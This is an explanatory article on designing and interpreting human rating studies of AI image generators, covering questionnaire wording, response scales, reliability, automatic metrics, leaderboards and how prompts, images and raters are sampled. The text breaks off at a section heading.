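# Human rating studies for image generators: questionnaires, scores and validity

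## What a human rating study of image generators is

An image generator is a model that makes images, usually from a text prompt. In a human rating study, researchers show people pictures from several generators, ask the same questions about each picture, turn the answers into numbers and compare the generators' averages. The questions are meant to measure a specific quality of the pictures, which psychologists call a construct. Two examples are photorealism, which is how much an image looks like a photograph of a real scene, and text-image alignment, which is how well an image matches its prompt or caption. Researchers can't measure either one directly, so they infer both from people's answers.

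*Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (Aziz, Rehman and colleagues, 2024) describes a human rating study of four image generators. It reports the questions, the spread of answers and the tests comparing pairs of generators, which is most of what a reader needs to redo the calculations.

### Why researchers ask people

The simplest reason to have people rate generated images is that people are the ones who look at them. But OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. No panel of raters can rate that many, and automatic scores are much cheaper.

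Two automatic scores turn up often. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A program feeds every picture through Inception, a neural network for recognising objects, and records the activations of one late layer as a list of numbers. It then summarises each set by the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$ of those lists, treats both sets as Gaussian, and computes

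$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(S_1) + \operatorname{tr}(S_2) - 2\operatorname{tr}\big((S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where 1 marks the real pictures, 2 marks the generated ones, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets resemble each other more. CLIPScore works on a single picture and its caption. The model CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, turns the picture into one vector and the caption into another, and the score comes from the cosine of the angle between them. It rises as the vectors come to point the same way.

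Aziz and colleagues note that FID changes with the choice of network and layer, and that real activations may not be Gaussian. FID is also calculated over a whole set of pictures, so one hand with six fingers barely changes a mean over thousands of images, though a person may spot it at once. Testing whether an automatic score tracks human judgement requires human ratings, which Aziz and colleagues collected in the last part of their work. CLIP and MS-SSIM, a measure that compares two pictures' brightness, contrast and structure at several sizes, agreed most closely with their raters' judgements.

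### The smallest complete study

Suppose a study compares two image generators, A and B, on two prompts, "a red bicycle against a wall" and "two dogs on a beach". Each generator makes one picture per prompt, which gives four pictures. Three raters look at all four in shuffled order, without knowing which generator made which. For each picture, they rate two statements about photorealism on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5), so the study collects 24 answers.

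Suppose rater 1 strongly agrees with one statement about A's bicycle and somewhat agrees with the other. The answers count as 5 and 4, and their mean is 4.5. Repeating this for every rater and picture yields twelve scores, which with invented answers might look like this:

| | A, bicycle | A, dogs | B, bicycle | B, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Rater 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
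| Rater 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Generator A averages 4.0 and generator B averages 3.0, so A leads by one point. Rater 3 gives every picture a lower score than rater 2 does, but this has little effect on the comparison because rater 3 scored both generators' pictures. If rater 3 had scored only B's pictures, part of the gap would have come from rater 3's stricter scoring. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. A leads by half a point on the bicycle prompt and by a point and a half on the dogs prompt, so three quarters of the gap comes from the dogs prompt. If B led by half a point on a third prompt, A's average lead would fall to half a point.

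Published studies have the same parts: prompts, generators, images, raters, questions, scores and a comparison. They have more of each and usually add a significance test.

### Items, scales and composite scores

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. The statements in the toy study are Likert items, which people answer by choosing from ordered options, typically ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They are named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert (pronounced LICK-ert), who published the technique in 1932 using options from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve".

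Likert distinguished a scale from the format for answering, though later writers often confuse the two. By a scale he meant what emerges from people's answers to a whole set of items, usually eight or more. The format was the row of options under each statement. In this stricter usage, a Likert scale is a set of Likert items that researchers score together to measure one construct. Aziz and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the five answer options themselves.

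The loose use of "Likert scale" hides a gap in the evidence. A reader who sees "we used a five-point Likert scale" learns how many response options each statement had, but not whether the statements measure the same thing. Researchers have to show that separately, usually with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among responses to the statements by a few unobserved variables.

A composite score is the sum or the mean of several items' answers. If rater $r$ answers $k$ items about image $i$, and $x_{rij}$ is the answer to item $j$ as a number from 1 to 5, the composite as a mean is

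$$C_{ri} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{rij}$$

With five items, the sum would run from 5 to 25 and the mean from 1 to 5. Both put the pictures in the same order, but most readers find the mean easier to interpret. Researchers use several items because a rater may misread one or click the wrong box, and because one statement rarely covers a whole construct. For example, textures can look right in a picture whose shadows fall the wrong way.

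Averaging a rater's answers treats the step from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" as equal to the step from neutral to "somewhat agree", though raters may not feel that the two are equal. It also discards the pattern of the answers. A 5 and a 1 average to 3, and so do two 3s, although the first rater found something excellent and something terrible in the picture and the second had no opinion.

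### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. Suppose fifty people give a picture of a street market a mean photorealism rating of 4.1, and another fifty, recruited in the same way, give it 2.9. The reliability is poor, because the first group's mean is a bad guide to how the second group answered.

Validity is the extent to which a score measures the construct it is supposed to measure. For example, a generated picture of a dragon on a rooftop might look like a photograph in every respect except its subject. If raters take the photorealism questions to be about whether the scene could happen, they will all give it low scores, and would do so again a week later. Their scores will be very reliable but a poor measure of photorealism, because they measure plausibility instead. Adding raters improves reliability,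 since averaging reduces random disagreements, but it doesn't correct a misreading that all the raters share.

### Ratings and preferences

So far, the rater has judged one picture at a time against the wording of an item, which researchers call an absolute rating. The main alternative is side-by-side preference, where the rater sees two pictures that different generators made from the same prompt and picks one.

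The public rankings of image generators mostly work by preference. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* is one of them. Users vote between paired pictures without knowing their makers, and Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo formula, the expected share of votes for generator A against generator B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

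where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. In late 2026 OpenAI's generators lead, with GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first at 1195 points and GPT Image 2.5 Flare second at 1189 on Artificial Analysis' board, whose newest entries date from September. If the board follows the usual formula, those 6 points amount to about 51 votes in 100, which is nothing much when each score carries a margin of 9 points either way. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023, stands 146th of 165 with 776 points, and against it Sunburst would win about 92 votes in 100.

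Only the differences between scores on the same board are meaningful. In the last week of November, the image generator in eleventh place on Arena, a rival voting site, had 1296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings. That is a hundred points more than the leader has on Artificial Analysis' board, but we can't conclude from this which of the two makes better pictures. IT之家 warns against comparing Arena's own boards with one another, and adds that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

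Ratings record how good raters think each image is, and questionnaires with items for separate constructs also capture some of the reason. A side-by-side vote records only which of two images a rater preferred, so the winner may still be a bad image, and its score doesn't show why people chose it. But voting makes small differences easier to see, and raters don't have to decide what a label like "somewhat agree" means, which two raters may interpret differently.

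### The design of Visual Verity

Aziz and colleagues also named their questionnaire Visual Verity. It covers three constructs: photorealism, text-image alignment and image quality. Image quality includes sharpness, colour, resolution and general satisfaction. They wrote five Likert items for each construct and dropped two of the fifteen after a factor analysis.

The researchers picked 20 photographs from a range of categories in MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images with captions written by people. Twenty was few enough that people would finish the survey. They then gave the captions of those photographs as prompts to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE. Each generator produced one picture per caption, which made 100 pictures including the original photographs.

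The researchers resized all the images to 299 by 299 pixels so that every source would appear on equal terms, and because the automatic metrics used later in their work required images of the same shape. A 1,024 by 1,024 image loses more than nine tenths of its pixels this way, so the raters judged a much smaller and less detailed image than a user of the generator would see.

The raters were 350 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and they earned 10.28 Canadian dollars an hour. Each person judged one photograph and four generated images, shown in random order with the caption but not the source. Participants had to spend at least 120 seconds on each picture, and the survey took them 16 minutes and 5 seconds on average. This gave 1,750 viewings, or 17 to 18 raters per picture if the survey software spread them evenly.

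Averaging the answers over items, raters and pictures gave these composite means, on a range from 1 to 5:

| Construct | Camera | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 4.06 | 3.63 | 2.75 | 3.30 | 2.04 |
| Image quality | 3.57 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 3.73 | 2.10 |
| Text-image alignment | 4.07 | 3.11 | 3.65 | 3.22 | 2.03 |

The table is no use for choosing an image generator today, because OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). It is still a good example of what composite scores can and can't show.

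GLIDE comes last on every construct, but the other three generators rank differently from one construct to the next. DALL-E 3 has the highest mean for image quality but trails DALL-E 2 by 0.88 in photorealism. A single overall score would hide these differences, because the averages over the three constructs are almost tied, at 3.55 for DALL-E 2, 3.46 for DALL-E 3 and 3.42 for Stable Diffusion. A preference vote can hide them too. On Artificial Analysis' board, DALL-E 3 is 234 points above DALL-E 2, which corresponds to winning roughly four votes in five, though voters saw different prompts and larger pictures may have contributed to the gap.

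The camera column provides a benchmark for photorealism. Real photographs scored 4.06 on looking like real photographs, so a 5 was out of reach in practice, and DALL-E 2's 3.63 is much closer to the practical maximum than to 5. For text-image alignment, the comparison favors the photographs because the captions were originally written to describe them, while the generators had to create a whole scene from one sentence.

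The image quality row is unusual because the photographs scored below every generator except GLIDE. Aziz and colleagues suggest that generators may be starting to match or surpass photography in some respects, but add that the result depends on the camera. That caveat deserves more weight than the suggestion. The study used 20 photographs from a collection that computer scientists built for recognising everyday objects, and raters saw them at 299 by 299 pixels. Scoring higher than those 20 pictures on sharpness and colour at that size does not show that a generator surpasses photography in general.

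## Writing the questions and the answer options

The meaning of Visual Verity's scores depends on how raters read its fifteen statements. Aziz and colleagues broke each construct into parts that a person can see in a picture and wrote an item for each part. For photorealism, the parts are the overall impression, the plausibility of the scene, the details, the textures and the lighting. The table lists all fifteen items under the researchers' codes, with CQ2M and CQ3M slightly shortened.

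| Code | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| PQ1R | The image looks like a photograph of a real scene. | Photorealism: overall impression |
| PQ2R | I can easily imagine seeing this image in the real world. | Photorealism: plausibility |
| PQ3R | The visual details in this image make it appear realistic. | Photorealism: detail |
| PQ4R | The textures in the image look natural and real. | Photorealism: texture |
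| PQ5R | The lighting and shadows in the image contribute to its realism. | Photorealism: light |
| IQ1G | The image is clear and sharp. | Quality: sharpness |
| IQ2G | The colors in the image are vibrant and lifelike. | Quality: colour |
| IQ3G | I am satisfied with the overall quality of this image. | Quality: satisfaction |
| IQ4G | The image has no visible artifacts or distortions. | Quality: flaws |
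| IQ5G | The resolution of the image meets my expectations. | Quality: resolution |
| CQ1M | The image perfectly aligns with the given caption. | Alignment: overall match |
| CQ2M | The elements in the image correspond to the scene in the caption. | Alignment: contents |
| CQ3M | My own caption for this image would closely match the provided one. | Alignment: rater's description |
| CQ4M | The image misses some details mentioned in the caption. | Alignment: omissions |
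| CQ5M | I feel the image is a true representation of the given caption. | Alignment: overall impression |

### Weak spots in the wording

IQ2G is a double-barrelled item, meaning that it combines two questions but allows only one answer. Colours can be lifelike but muted, as in a foggy street, or vibrant but unrealistic, as in an oversaturated sunset. A rater who sees either picture has to choose which adjective to judge or settle for "neutral", and the researcher can't tell afterwards how the rater decided. IQ1G and PQ4R also join two adjectives, but "clear" and "sharp" usually apply to the same pictures, so the problem is small.

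Answers to IQ5G depend on the rater as well as the picture. Someone who edits photographs professionally will expect more than someone who mostly sees pictures on a phone. Every picture in the study had the same resolution, so any difference between the generators' scores on this item must come from something else, such as blur or a general liking for the picture.

All five photorealism statements contain the word "real", "realistic" or "realism". A rater who has already decided that a picture looks fake may repeat that verdict five times, even if the shadows fall correctly. PQ5R makes this more likely because it is about whether the lighting contributes to the picture's realism, and a rater who sees no realism can hardly agree that it does. A statement about whether the shadows match the light source would give information less tied to the overall verdict. PQ2R is also ambiguous. Aziz and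 colleagues meant it to cover plausibility, but a rater who takes it literally could agree that a picture of a dragon is easy to imagine in the real world, because such a picture could appear on a cinema poster.

The word "perfectly" in CQ1M sets a threshold for agreement. If a picture shows three of the four objects in its caption, a strict rater might strongly disagree that the match is perfect while a lenient one somewhat agrees, even though both noticed the same omission.

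IQ4G and CQ4M, which the researchers later dropped, are awkward for other reasons. For IQ4G, a rater who sees a melted hand must disagree that the picture has no flaws, which is a double negative. The rater also may not know that "artifact" means a flaw left by the process that made the image. CQ4M is the only reverse-worded item of the fifteen, so agreeing with it counts against the image.

### One question per quality

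Asking five items per construct takes time, so a study of many generators may use only one. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 generators in a benchmark called HEIM. Raters answered one question on each of five qualities: alignment, photorealism, clarity of the subject, aesthetics and originality. At least five crowd workers judged each image. With only one question per quality, any fault in its wording directly affects the score.

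The preprint of *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* lists all the answer options. The options for alignment run from no match at all, through "significant", "several minor" and "a few minor" discrepancies, to an exact match. These are good options because two raters who notice the same mistakes have a fair chance of choosing the same one.

The options for photorealism are less well chosen, because they mix how a picture looks with where the rater thinks it came from. The second-lowest is "Probably an AI-generated photo, but photorealistic", so a rater who finds a picture entirely photorealistic but guesses from its subject that it is AI-generated gives it 2 out of 5. On Visual Verity's PQ1R, the same rater could strongly agree that it looks like a photograph.

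This may partly explain why no generator in HEIM scored above 3 for photorealism, even though one of them, DALL-E 2, averaged 3.63 in Visual Verity. Photographs scored higher in HEIM (4.48) than in Visual Verity (4.06). The two studies used different pictures and raters, so the wording can't be the only cause of these differences.

The question about the subject's clarity has three options, and the middle one is "I don't know. It's hard to tell." Scoring that answer as a midpoint treats an unsure rater as if they had judged the subject half clear. It is safer to offer "unsure" as a separate option and leave it out of the average.

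A single question can also cover too much. The annotation guide in *ImageReward* (2023), a project on predicting people's preferences among generated images, includes an overall rating from 1 to 7 that combines alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. A low rating could mean that the image didn't match its prompt, looked broken or was offensive. The guide has a separate alignment question, which makes the overall rating easier to interpret.

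### Agreeing with a statement or answering a question

Visual Verity's raters agree or disagree with statements, while HEIM's raters answer questions whose options describe the quality itself, which survey researchers call item-specific options. *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* (2024) also used item-specific options, for a question close to Visual Verity's IQ1G. Its raters chose between very blurry, partially blurry, essentially clear and very clear, instead of rating their agreement that an image was clear and sharp.

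Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, biases answers to agree-disagree items. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) note in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that researchers have documented this bias for more than five decades. They compared agree-disagree and item-specific questions in multitrait-multimethod experiments, where the same people answer questions on the same topics in more than one format. This lets researchers estimate how much of the variation in the answers comes from people's opinions and how much from the format or chance.

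Saris and colleagues concluded that agree-disagree questions gave lower-quality data than comparable questions with item-specific options. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*, which summarizes this line of experiments, reports that item-specific options did much better in most countries. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) reports that the American National Election Study has rewritten response options to make them item-specific.

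Agree-disagree items also require more work from raters. A rater asked "How sharp is this image?" judges the sharpness and picks the option that fits. A rater given the statement "The image is clear and sharp" must also decide how sharp an image has to be to fit that description, then convert the difference into a degree of agreement. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2014), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales*, list this extra work as one of the format's faults. They attribute the format's popularity to its items being easy to write and quick and cheap to administer.

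The evidence comes from opinion surveys and may not fully apply to image ratings. Raters can check a statement against the picture on the screen, which probably makes automatic agreement less likely than with a question on a topic such as trust in politicians.

### Reverse wording

The traditional remedy for acquiescence is to reverse some of the items. Suppose that a rater's honest answer to a normal item is $t$ on the five-point scale, and that the habit of agreeing adds $a$ points. The recorded answer is $t + a$. On a perfectly mirrored reverse-worded item the honest answer would be $6 - t$, and the habit turns it into $6 - t + a$. Researchers recode such an item by subtracting the answer from 6, which gives $t - a$. With $p$ normal and $q$ reversed items, the composite is

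$$C = t + a\,\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Raters' tendency to agree with statements cancels out of the average score when half the items are reversed. Visual Verity's alignment items had four normal statements and one reversed statement, CQ4M, so 60 percent of this bias remains. Without CQ4M, all of it remains.

How much the bias toward agreeing matters depends on how the score is used. The bias cancels out of the differences between generators, as a strict rater's low scores do, if every rater judges all the generators and adds the same $a$ each time. But it raises the correlations among items, because people who agree readily give higher answers to every statement, and this makes the items seem to have more in common than they do. It also shrinks differences near the top of the scale, because nobody can go above 5.

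Reverse wording can also introduce errors. Suppose a rater thinks a picture matches its caption perfectly, overlooks the word "misses" in CQ4M and ticks "strongly agree" for all five statements. Recoding turns the CQ4M answer into a 1, and the composite falls from 5 to 4.2. Raters can easily make this mistake when every other statement on the page is worded positively.

CQ4M also isn't the exact opposite of the items next to it. A picture can leave out one small detail and still be a fair representation of its caption, so a careful rater could agree with both CQ4M and CQ5M. A single reversed item can help researchers spot people who tick the same box for every item, but it does little to balance a scale. Direct questions with item-specific options work better, because raters don't have to agree or disagree with a statement.

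### The number of options and their labels

The best number of answer options depends on the question format. Revilla and colleagues recommend five for agree-disagree scales, because seven or eleven gave lower-quality data in their four experiments. For bipolar scales, which run between opposites such as dislike and like, Malhotra and Krosnick report that seven-point scales were more accurate than those with three, five or nine points. Visual Verity's five options therefore suit its agree-disagree items, but the same number may not suit a questionnaire with direct questions.

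Many researchers label only the ends of the scale, for example 1 for "worst" and 5 for "best". Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) criticise this practice in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Each rater has to decide what 2, 3 and 4 mean, and two people who see the same flaws may decide differently. Visual Verity labels all five options, but the labels describe degrees of agreement, so raters still have no guidance on how many missing objects make a match "somewhat" good.

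A continuous scale removes the steps. In *RAISE*, Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025) had 47 people rate how real pictures looked on a scale from 0 to 100. The set held 480 pictures from Stable Diffusion and 120 photographs. Each person first practised on five sample pictures, chosen to match the labels along the scale, and then rated 150 pictures in each of two sessions. After the researchers excluded three unreliable raters, the photographs averaged 76.56 and the generated pictures 60.98. The researchers had picked the generated pictures by hand to cover a wide range of realness, so 60.98 is a poor measure of how real the generator's pictures usually look.

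Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to measure realness separately from quality, but their scale used the usual labels for picture quality: Bad, Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent. These labels make the two harder to separate. A blurred holiday snapshot is obviously real, but few people would call it excellent.

Finer scales also add little precision. Rounding a rater's impression to the nearest of five points adds an error with a variance of about $1/12$ of a squared point, if impressions fall evenly between the options. If raters' opinions of a picture have a variance of 1, rounding raises the standard error of a mean over 20 raters (the typical size of its chance error) from 0.224 to 0.233. Two extra raters would offset this increase. A continuous scale is useful when many pictures have similar ratings near the top, but the choice of labels deserves more attention than the number of steps.

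### An experiment on specific wording

Otani and colleagues tested how much wording matters. They had crowd workers rate 200 pairs of pictures and captions from COCO for alignment and for fidelity, their word for photorealism. Half the pictures were photographs and half were made by Stable Diffusion. One version of the task had general questions and typical five-point labels, while the other had more specific questions and labels. For fidelity, workers rated the picture's quality in the general version and whether it looked real or AI-generated in the specific one.

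Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Replacing the general wording with the specific wording raised alpha from 0.07, barely above chance, to 0.26 for alignment, and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity.

The alignment result is clearer evidence about wording, since both versions of the question asked about the same quality. The fidelity versions differed in what they measured as well as in wording. People may agree more about whether a picture is real than about how good it is, especially when half the pictures are photographs. Specific wording helps, but agreement between raters is low even in the better results.

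The full study used the specific version, and its instructions also gave an example to separate the two qualities. The example picture had irregular textures, but the man, the bicycle and the friend on the back were all easy to recognise. The instructions told raters to count it as an exact match and to judge the textures under fidelity. With Visual Verity's statements, raters have to separate the two qualities themselves.

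### Four ways to judge alignment

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, changed the whole task and not only its wording. They collected about 108,000 answers from 40 people on pictures that four generators had made from 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from existing datasets. The researchers wrote the other half, largely with a language model, to test particular skills such as counting and negation. Three raters judged each picture, or pair of pictures, in each of four formats:

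- **Five-point rating.** Raters said how consistent the picture was with the prompt, from 1 to 5, or chose "Unsure". The researchers call this Likert, though it is a direct question and nobody agrees or disagrees with anything.
- **Word by word.** Raters marked every word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure.
- **Generated questions.** Raters answered a series of questions that software had written from the prompt.
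- **Side by side.** Raters chose the better aligned of two pictures, or "Unsure".

These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the generators or pairs of generators:

| Format | Existing prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Generated questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Five-point rating | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The low figures for side-by-side choices are surprising, because people usually find comparisons easier than ratings. The coefficient may be part of the reason. Raters agree easily when some pictures are excellent and others hopeless, but two pictures from the same prompt are often about equally good, so choosing between them is close to a coin toss. The table therefore compares the three single-picture formats more fairly than it compares ratings with preferences.

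Word-by-word marking took about 30 seconds longer per picture than the five-point rating, which adds 200 hours over 2,000 prompts, four generators and three raters. It records which words the generator failed to show, which no overall rating can do, but a researcher who only wants a ranking may not need that detail. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the new prompts on which raters tended to agree, all three formats for single pictures ranked the generators in the same order. The five-point rating also best predicted the side-by-side winner in five of twelve comparisons, more than either of the other two formats.

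Even when raters agree completely, a bad question can produce a wrong score. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", the software generated a question about whether there were cars, so raters who correctly answered no lowered the picture's score. Three of the four image generators scored 0.5 out of 1 on the generated questions but got full marks in both other formats.

### Marking the defects themselves

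In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) argue that the format should suit what raters are judging. Six people with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged pictures from three generators, with 30 prompts for each kind of task. All six used every format, so differences between formats can't come from differences between raters.

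To measure visual artifacts, Eldesokey and colleagues first asked raters to score each picture from 1 to 5. They then asked raters to brush over the regions that looked wrong, and used the share of pixels marked as the score. For text inside pictures, such as the words on a shop sign, they tried a yes-or-no question, a five-point rating and a judgement on each word. Besides Krippendorff's alpha, they report extreme disagreement, which is the share of pictures whose highest and lowest scores differ by at least 40 percent of the scale (two points on a scale from 1 to 5).

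| Task | Format | Alpha (95% interval) | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Five-point rating | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.50) | 62.2% |
| Artifacts | Brush | 0.82 (0.56 to 0.89) | 0% |
| Text | Yes or no | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.75) | 28.75% |
| Text | Five-point rating | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.86) | 18.75% |
| Text | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.94) | 3.9% |

The 62.2 percent figure is a reason for caution about rating artifacts on a five-point scale, since even experts often differed by two points or more. Some of this disagreement may come from the double-barrelled wording, because a single rating covered both realism and the absence of artifacts.

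The 0 percent for brushing is weak evidence that raters agreed. If the score can run from 0 to 1, two raters count as disagreeing extremely only when the areas they mark differ by 40 percent of the whole picture. One rater could brush over a mangled hand that fills 3 percent of the picture while another marked nothing, and this would not count as extreme disagreement. In the study's later comparison of four generators, artifact scores ran from 0.995 to 0.998 out of 1, so the marked areas were probably tiny. The alpha of 0.82 is better evidence, though its interval is wide.

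Brushing also measures the area of a flaw, not its seriousness. A sixth finger covers few pixels but can ruin a portrait. Raters also can't brush over a missing arm, and Eldesokey and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully capture missing parts.

The text results make a more moderate case. A yes-or-no answer treats one misspelt letter like complete gibberish, so raters who see the same small error may land at opposite ends. The five-point rating did better. Judging each word did better still, although the intervals for those two overlap. The word-level score is

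$$\frac{\max(0,\; N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{extra}})}{N_{\text{words}}}$$

where $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of correct words, $N_{\text{extra}}$ is the number of gaps where unwanted text appears, and $N_{\text{words}}$ is the number of words in the requested text. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the generator misspells the last word, the score is 2/3. If it also adds a stray word, the score falls to 1/3.

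Raters sometimes don't know the answer. When asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, they chose "Unsure" 63 percent of the time. Showing them reference pictures cut this to 2.5 percent. Alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57 with yes-or-no answers, and to 0.64 when raters graded the similarity. Eldesokey and colleagues kept the five-point rating for overall beauty, where there is nothing to brush over or count.

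### Rewriting one item

Visual Verity's IQ2G, "The colors in the image are vibrant and lifelike", could become:

How natural do the colours in this image look?

1. Not at all natural
2. Slightly natural
3. Moderately natural
4. Very natural
5. Completely natural

A separate box would read "There are no colours to judge".

The new version leaves out "vibrant", so the foggy street can now get the top score. It also replaces "lifelike" with "natural", which fits a car park as well as a face. A researcher who cares about vividness can add a second question, with options from "much too dull" to "much too vivid". The best answer is in the middle, so the raw score doesn't belong in an average where higher means better.

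The item is now phrased as a question to avoid giving raters a statement to agree with. Each option's label describes colour, so raters don't have to convert a judgement about colour into a level of agreement. Seven options might measure a little more finely, but five match the range of the rest of the questionnaire. The separate box is for black-and-white pictures, which raters with no better answer would otherwise score 3.

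The new question may still fit photorealism better than image quality, because unnatural colours are one sign that a picture was generated. A pilot could show the same pictures, including some foggy streets and some oversaturated sunsets, to two groups of raters and give each group a different version of the question. If the new wording works, raters who see it should agree more about those pictures and rate the foggy streets higher relative to the sunsets than the other group does.

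## Choosing prompts, images and raters

A rating study asks some people about some pictures, and its readers want to generalize the results to other people and pictures. How well they can do so depends on three samples. The prompts represent whatever users might ask for. The pictures from each prompt represent everything the generator could have made from it, because most generators produce a different picture each time. The raters represent a wider public. A large sample of one kind can't make up for a small sample of another. For example, 1,000 raters looking at pictures from five prompts give a precise answer about only those five prompts.

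### Which prompts, and how many

Otani and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts affects generators' scores. They took ratings of four generators on 1,000 COCO captions, recalculated the scores from a smaller random sample of the captions, and repeated this 500 times. When the samples were small, the generators' scores overlapped widely, and a different sample could change the ranking. They concluded that comparing these four generators takes more than 100 prompts, though elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as more than 500. Visual Verity used 20 captions, far fewer than either figure. Comparing generators that are closer in quality takes even more prompts.

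The kind of prompt can also affect whether a study finds a difference between generators. On the COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs, raters gave the older generator LAFITE 3.73 for alignment and GLIDE 2.96. On DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts that includes long texts, rare words and misspellings, the two scored 3.35 and 3.41, which wasn't a significant difference.

Researchers can write their prompts or collect them from users. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) did both in *EvalMuse-40K*. They had GPT-4 write half of their 4,000 prompts to test particular skills, such as counting objects or rendering text. The other half came from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts by real users. The researchers drew 100,000 of these at random, sorted them by features such as subject and style, and used an optimisation method to pick 2,000 that covered the categories about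 equally.

Covering all prompt categories equally makes weaknesses on rare requests easier to find, but the average score no longer describes typical use. Suppose 60 percent of users' prompts ask for portraits, and generator A leads B by half a point on portraits and trails by half a point on everything else. A leads by 0.1 points on average across users' prompts, but trails by 0.3 in a balanced sample where portraits are one of five categories. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each category by its share of users' prompts, if they know that share.

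### Which picture from each prompt

Many generators start from random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. The same model with the same settings and seed will normally reproduce the same picture. If researchers fix their seeds in advance and publish them, others can check that nobody chose the pictures by hand. Using the same seed in two generators doesn't make their pictures comparable, since each model turns the noise into something different.

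*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested how well generators depict social activities in 16 countries. It used ten pictures per prompt from each of three open models, with consecutive seeds starting at 42, but only one per prompt from each of three proprietary models because of the cost. One picture per prompt is enough to estimate a generator's average over hundreds of prompts, but it is weak evidence about any single prompt, because a bad picture may be due to chance.

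Hand-picking images can make one generator appear better than another when the two are equally good. If a generator's scores for one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of four images will typically score about half a point above the average. Otani and colleagues suggest that same difference as a cautious threshold for believing that one source beats another. Picking the best of four is reasonable when users do the same, but only if the researchers do it for every generator, by the same rule, and report it.

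### Showing the pictures

Blinding means hiding which generator made each picture, so raters can't reward a name they like. Removing the name may not be enough, because a visible watermark or an unusual picture shape can also reveal the source.

The order in which raters see the pictures matters because a passable picture may look better after a terrible one, and because people get tired. Shuffling the pictures separately for each rater spreads these effects over the generators. With Visual Verity's 350 raters and five sources, a random order puts each source first about 70 times. A small study can't rely on chance, but it can rotate the order so that every generator appears equally often in each position.

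Every choice of picture size has a drawback. The nine generators compared in *D-Judge* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) produce pictures from 224 by 224 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Showing each picture at its original size lets raters see what users would get, but the size may reveal its source. Shrinking all pictures to one small size, as Visual Verity did, avoids this but hides detail. Original size is usually better for supporting a claim about what users see.

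### Which raters see which pictures

In a fully crossed design, every rater judges every picture. This is the cleanest design, but four generators and 100 prompts already make 400 pictures, so large studies usually give each person only some of them. Strict raters then have little effect on the comparison if each person rates the same number of pictures from every generator. If a separate group rates each generator, no later calculation can separate the groups' strictness from the pictures' quality.

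Han and colleagues gave each prompt to a random subset of their 20 generators, producing 40,000 pictures from 4,000 prompts, an average of ten per prompt. Some generators will have been given easier prompts than others, which evens out over thousands of prompts but wouldn't in a study with only 20 prompts.

Dividing the pictures into batches with separate raters also reduces precision. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports simulations based on ratings of AI safety and toxic language. Giving each batch its own raters added variance, and in the toxicity data the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. The items were not pictures, so these numbers may not apply to image ratings, but batches of pictures can have the same problem.

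In crowd work, a few fast workers can end up doing most of the tasks. Otani and colleagues allowed each person at most 40 tasks in their pilot and 250 in the main study. The main COCO study collected 15,000 sets of ratings from 148 people, so the limit kept each person's share to at most 1.7 percent.

### Who should rate

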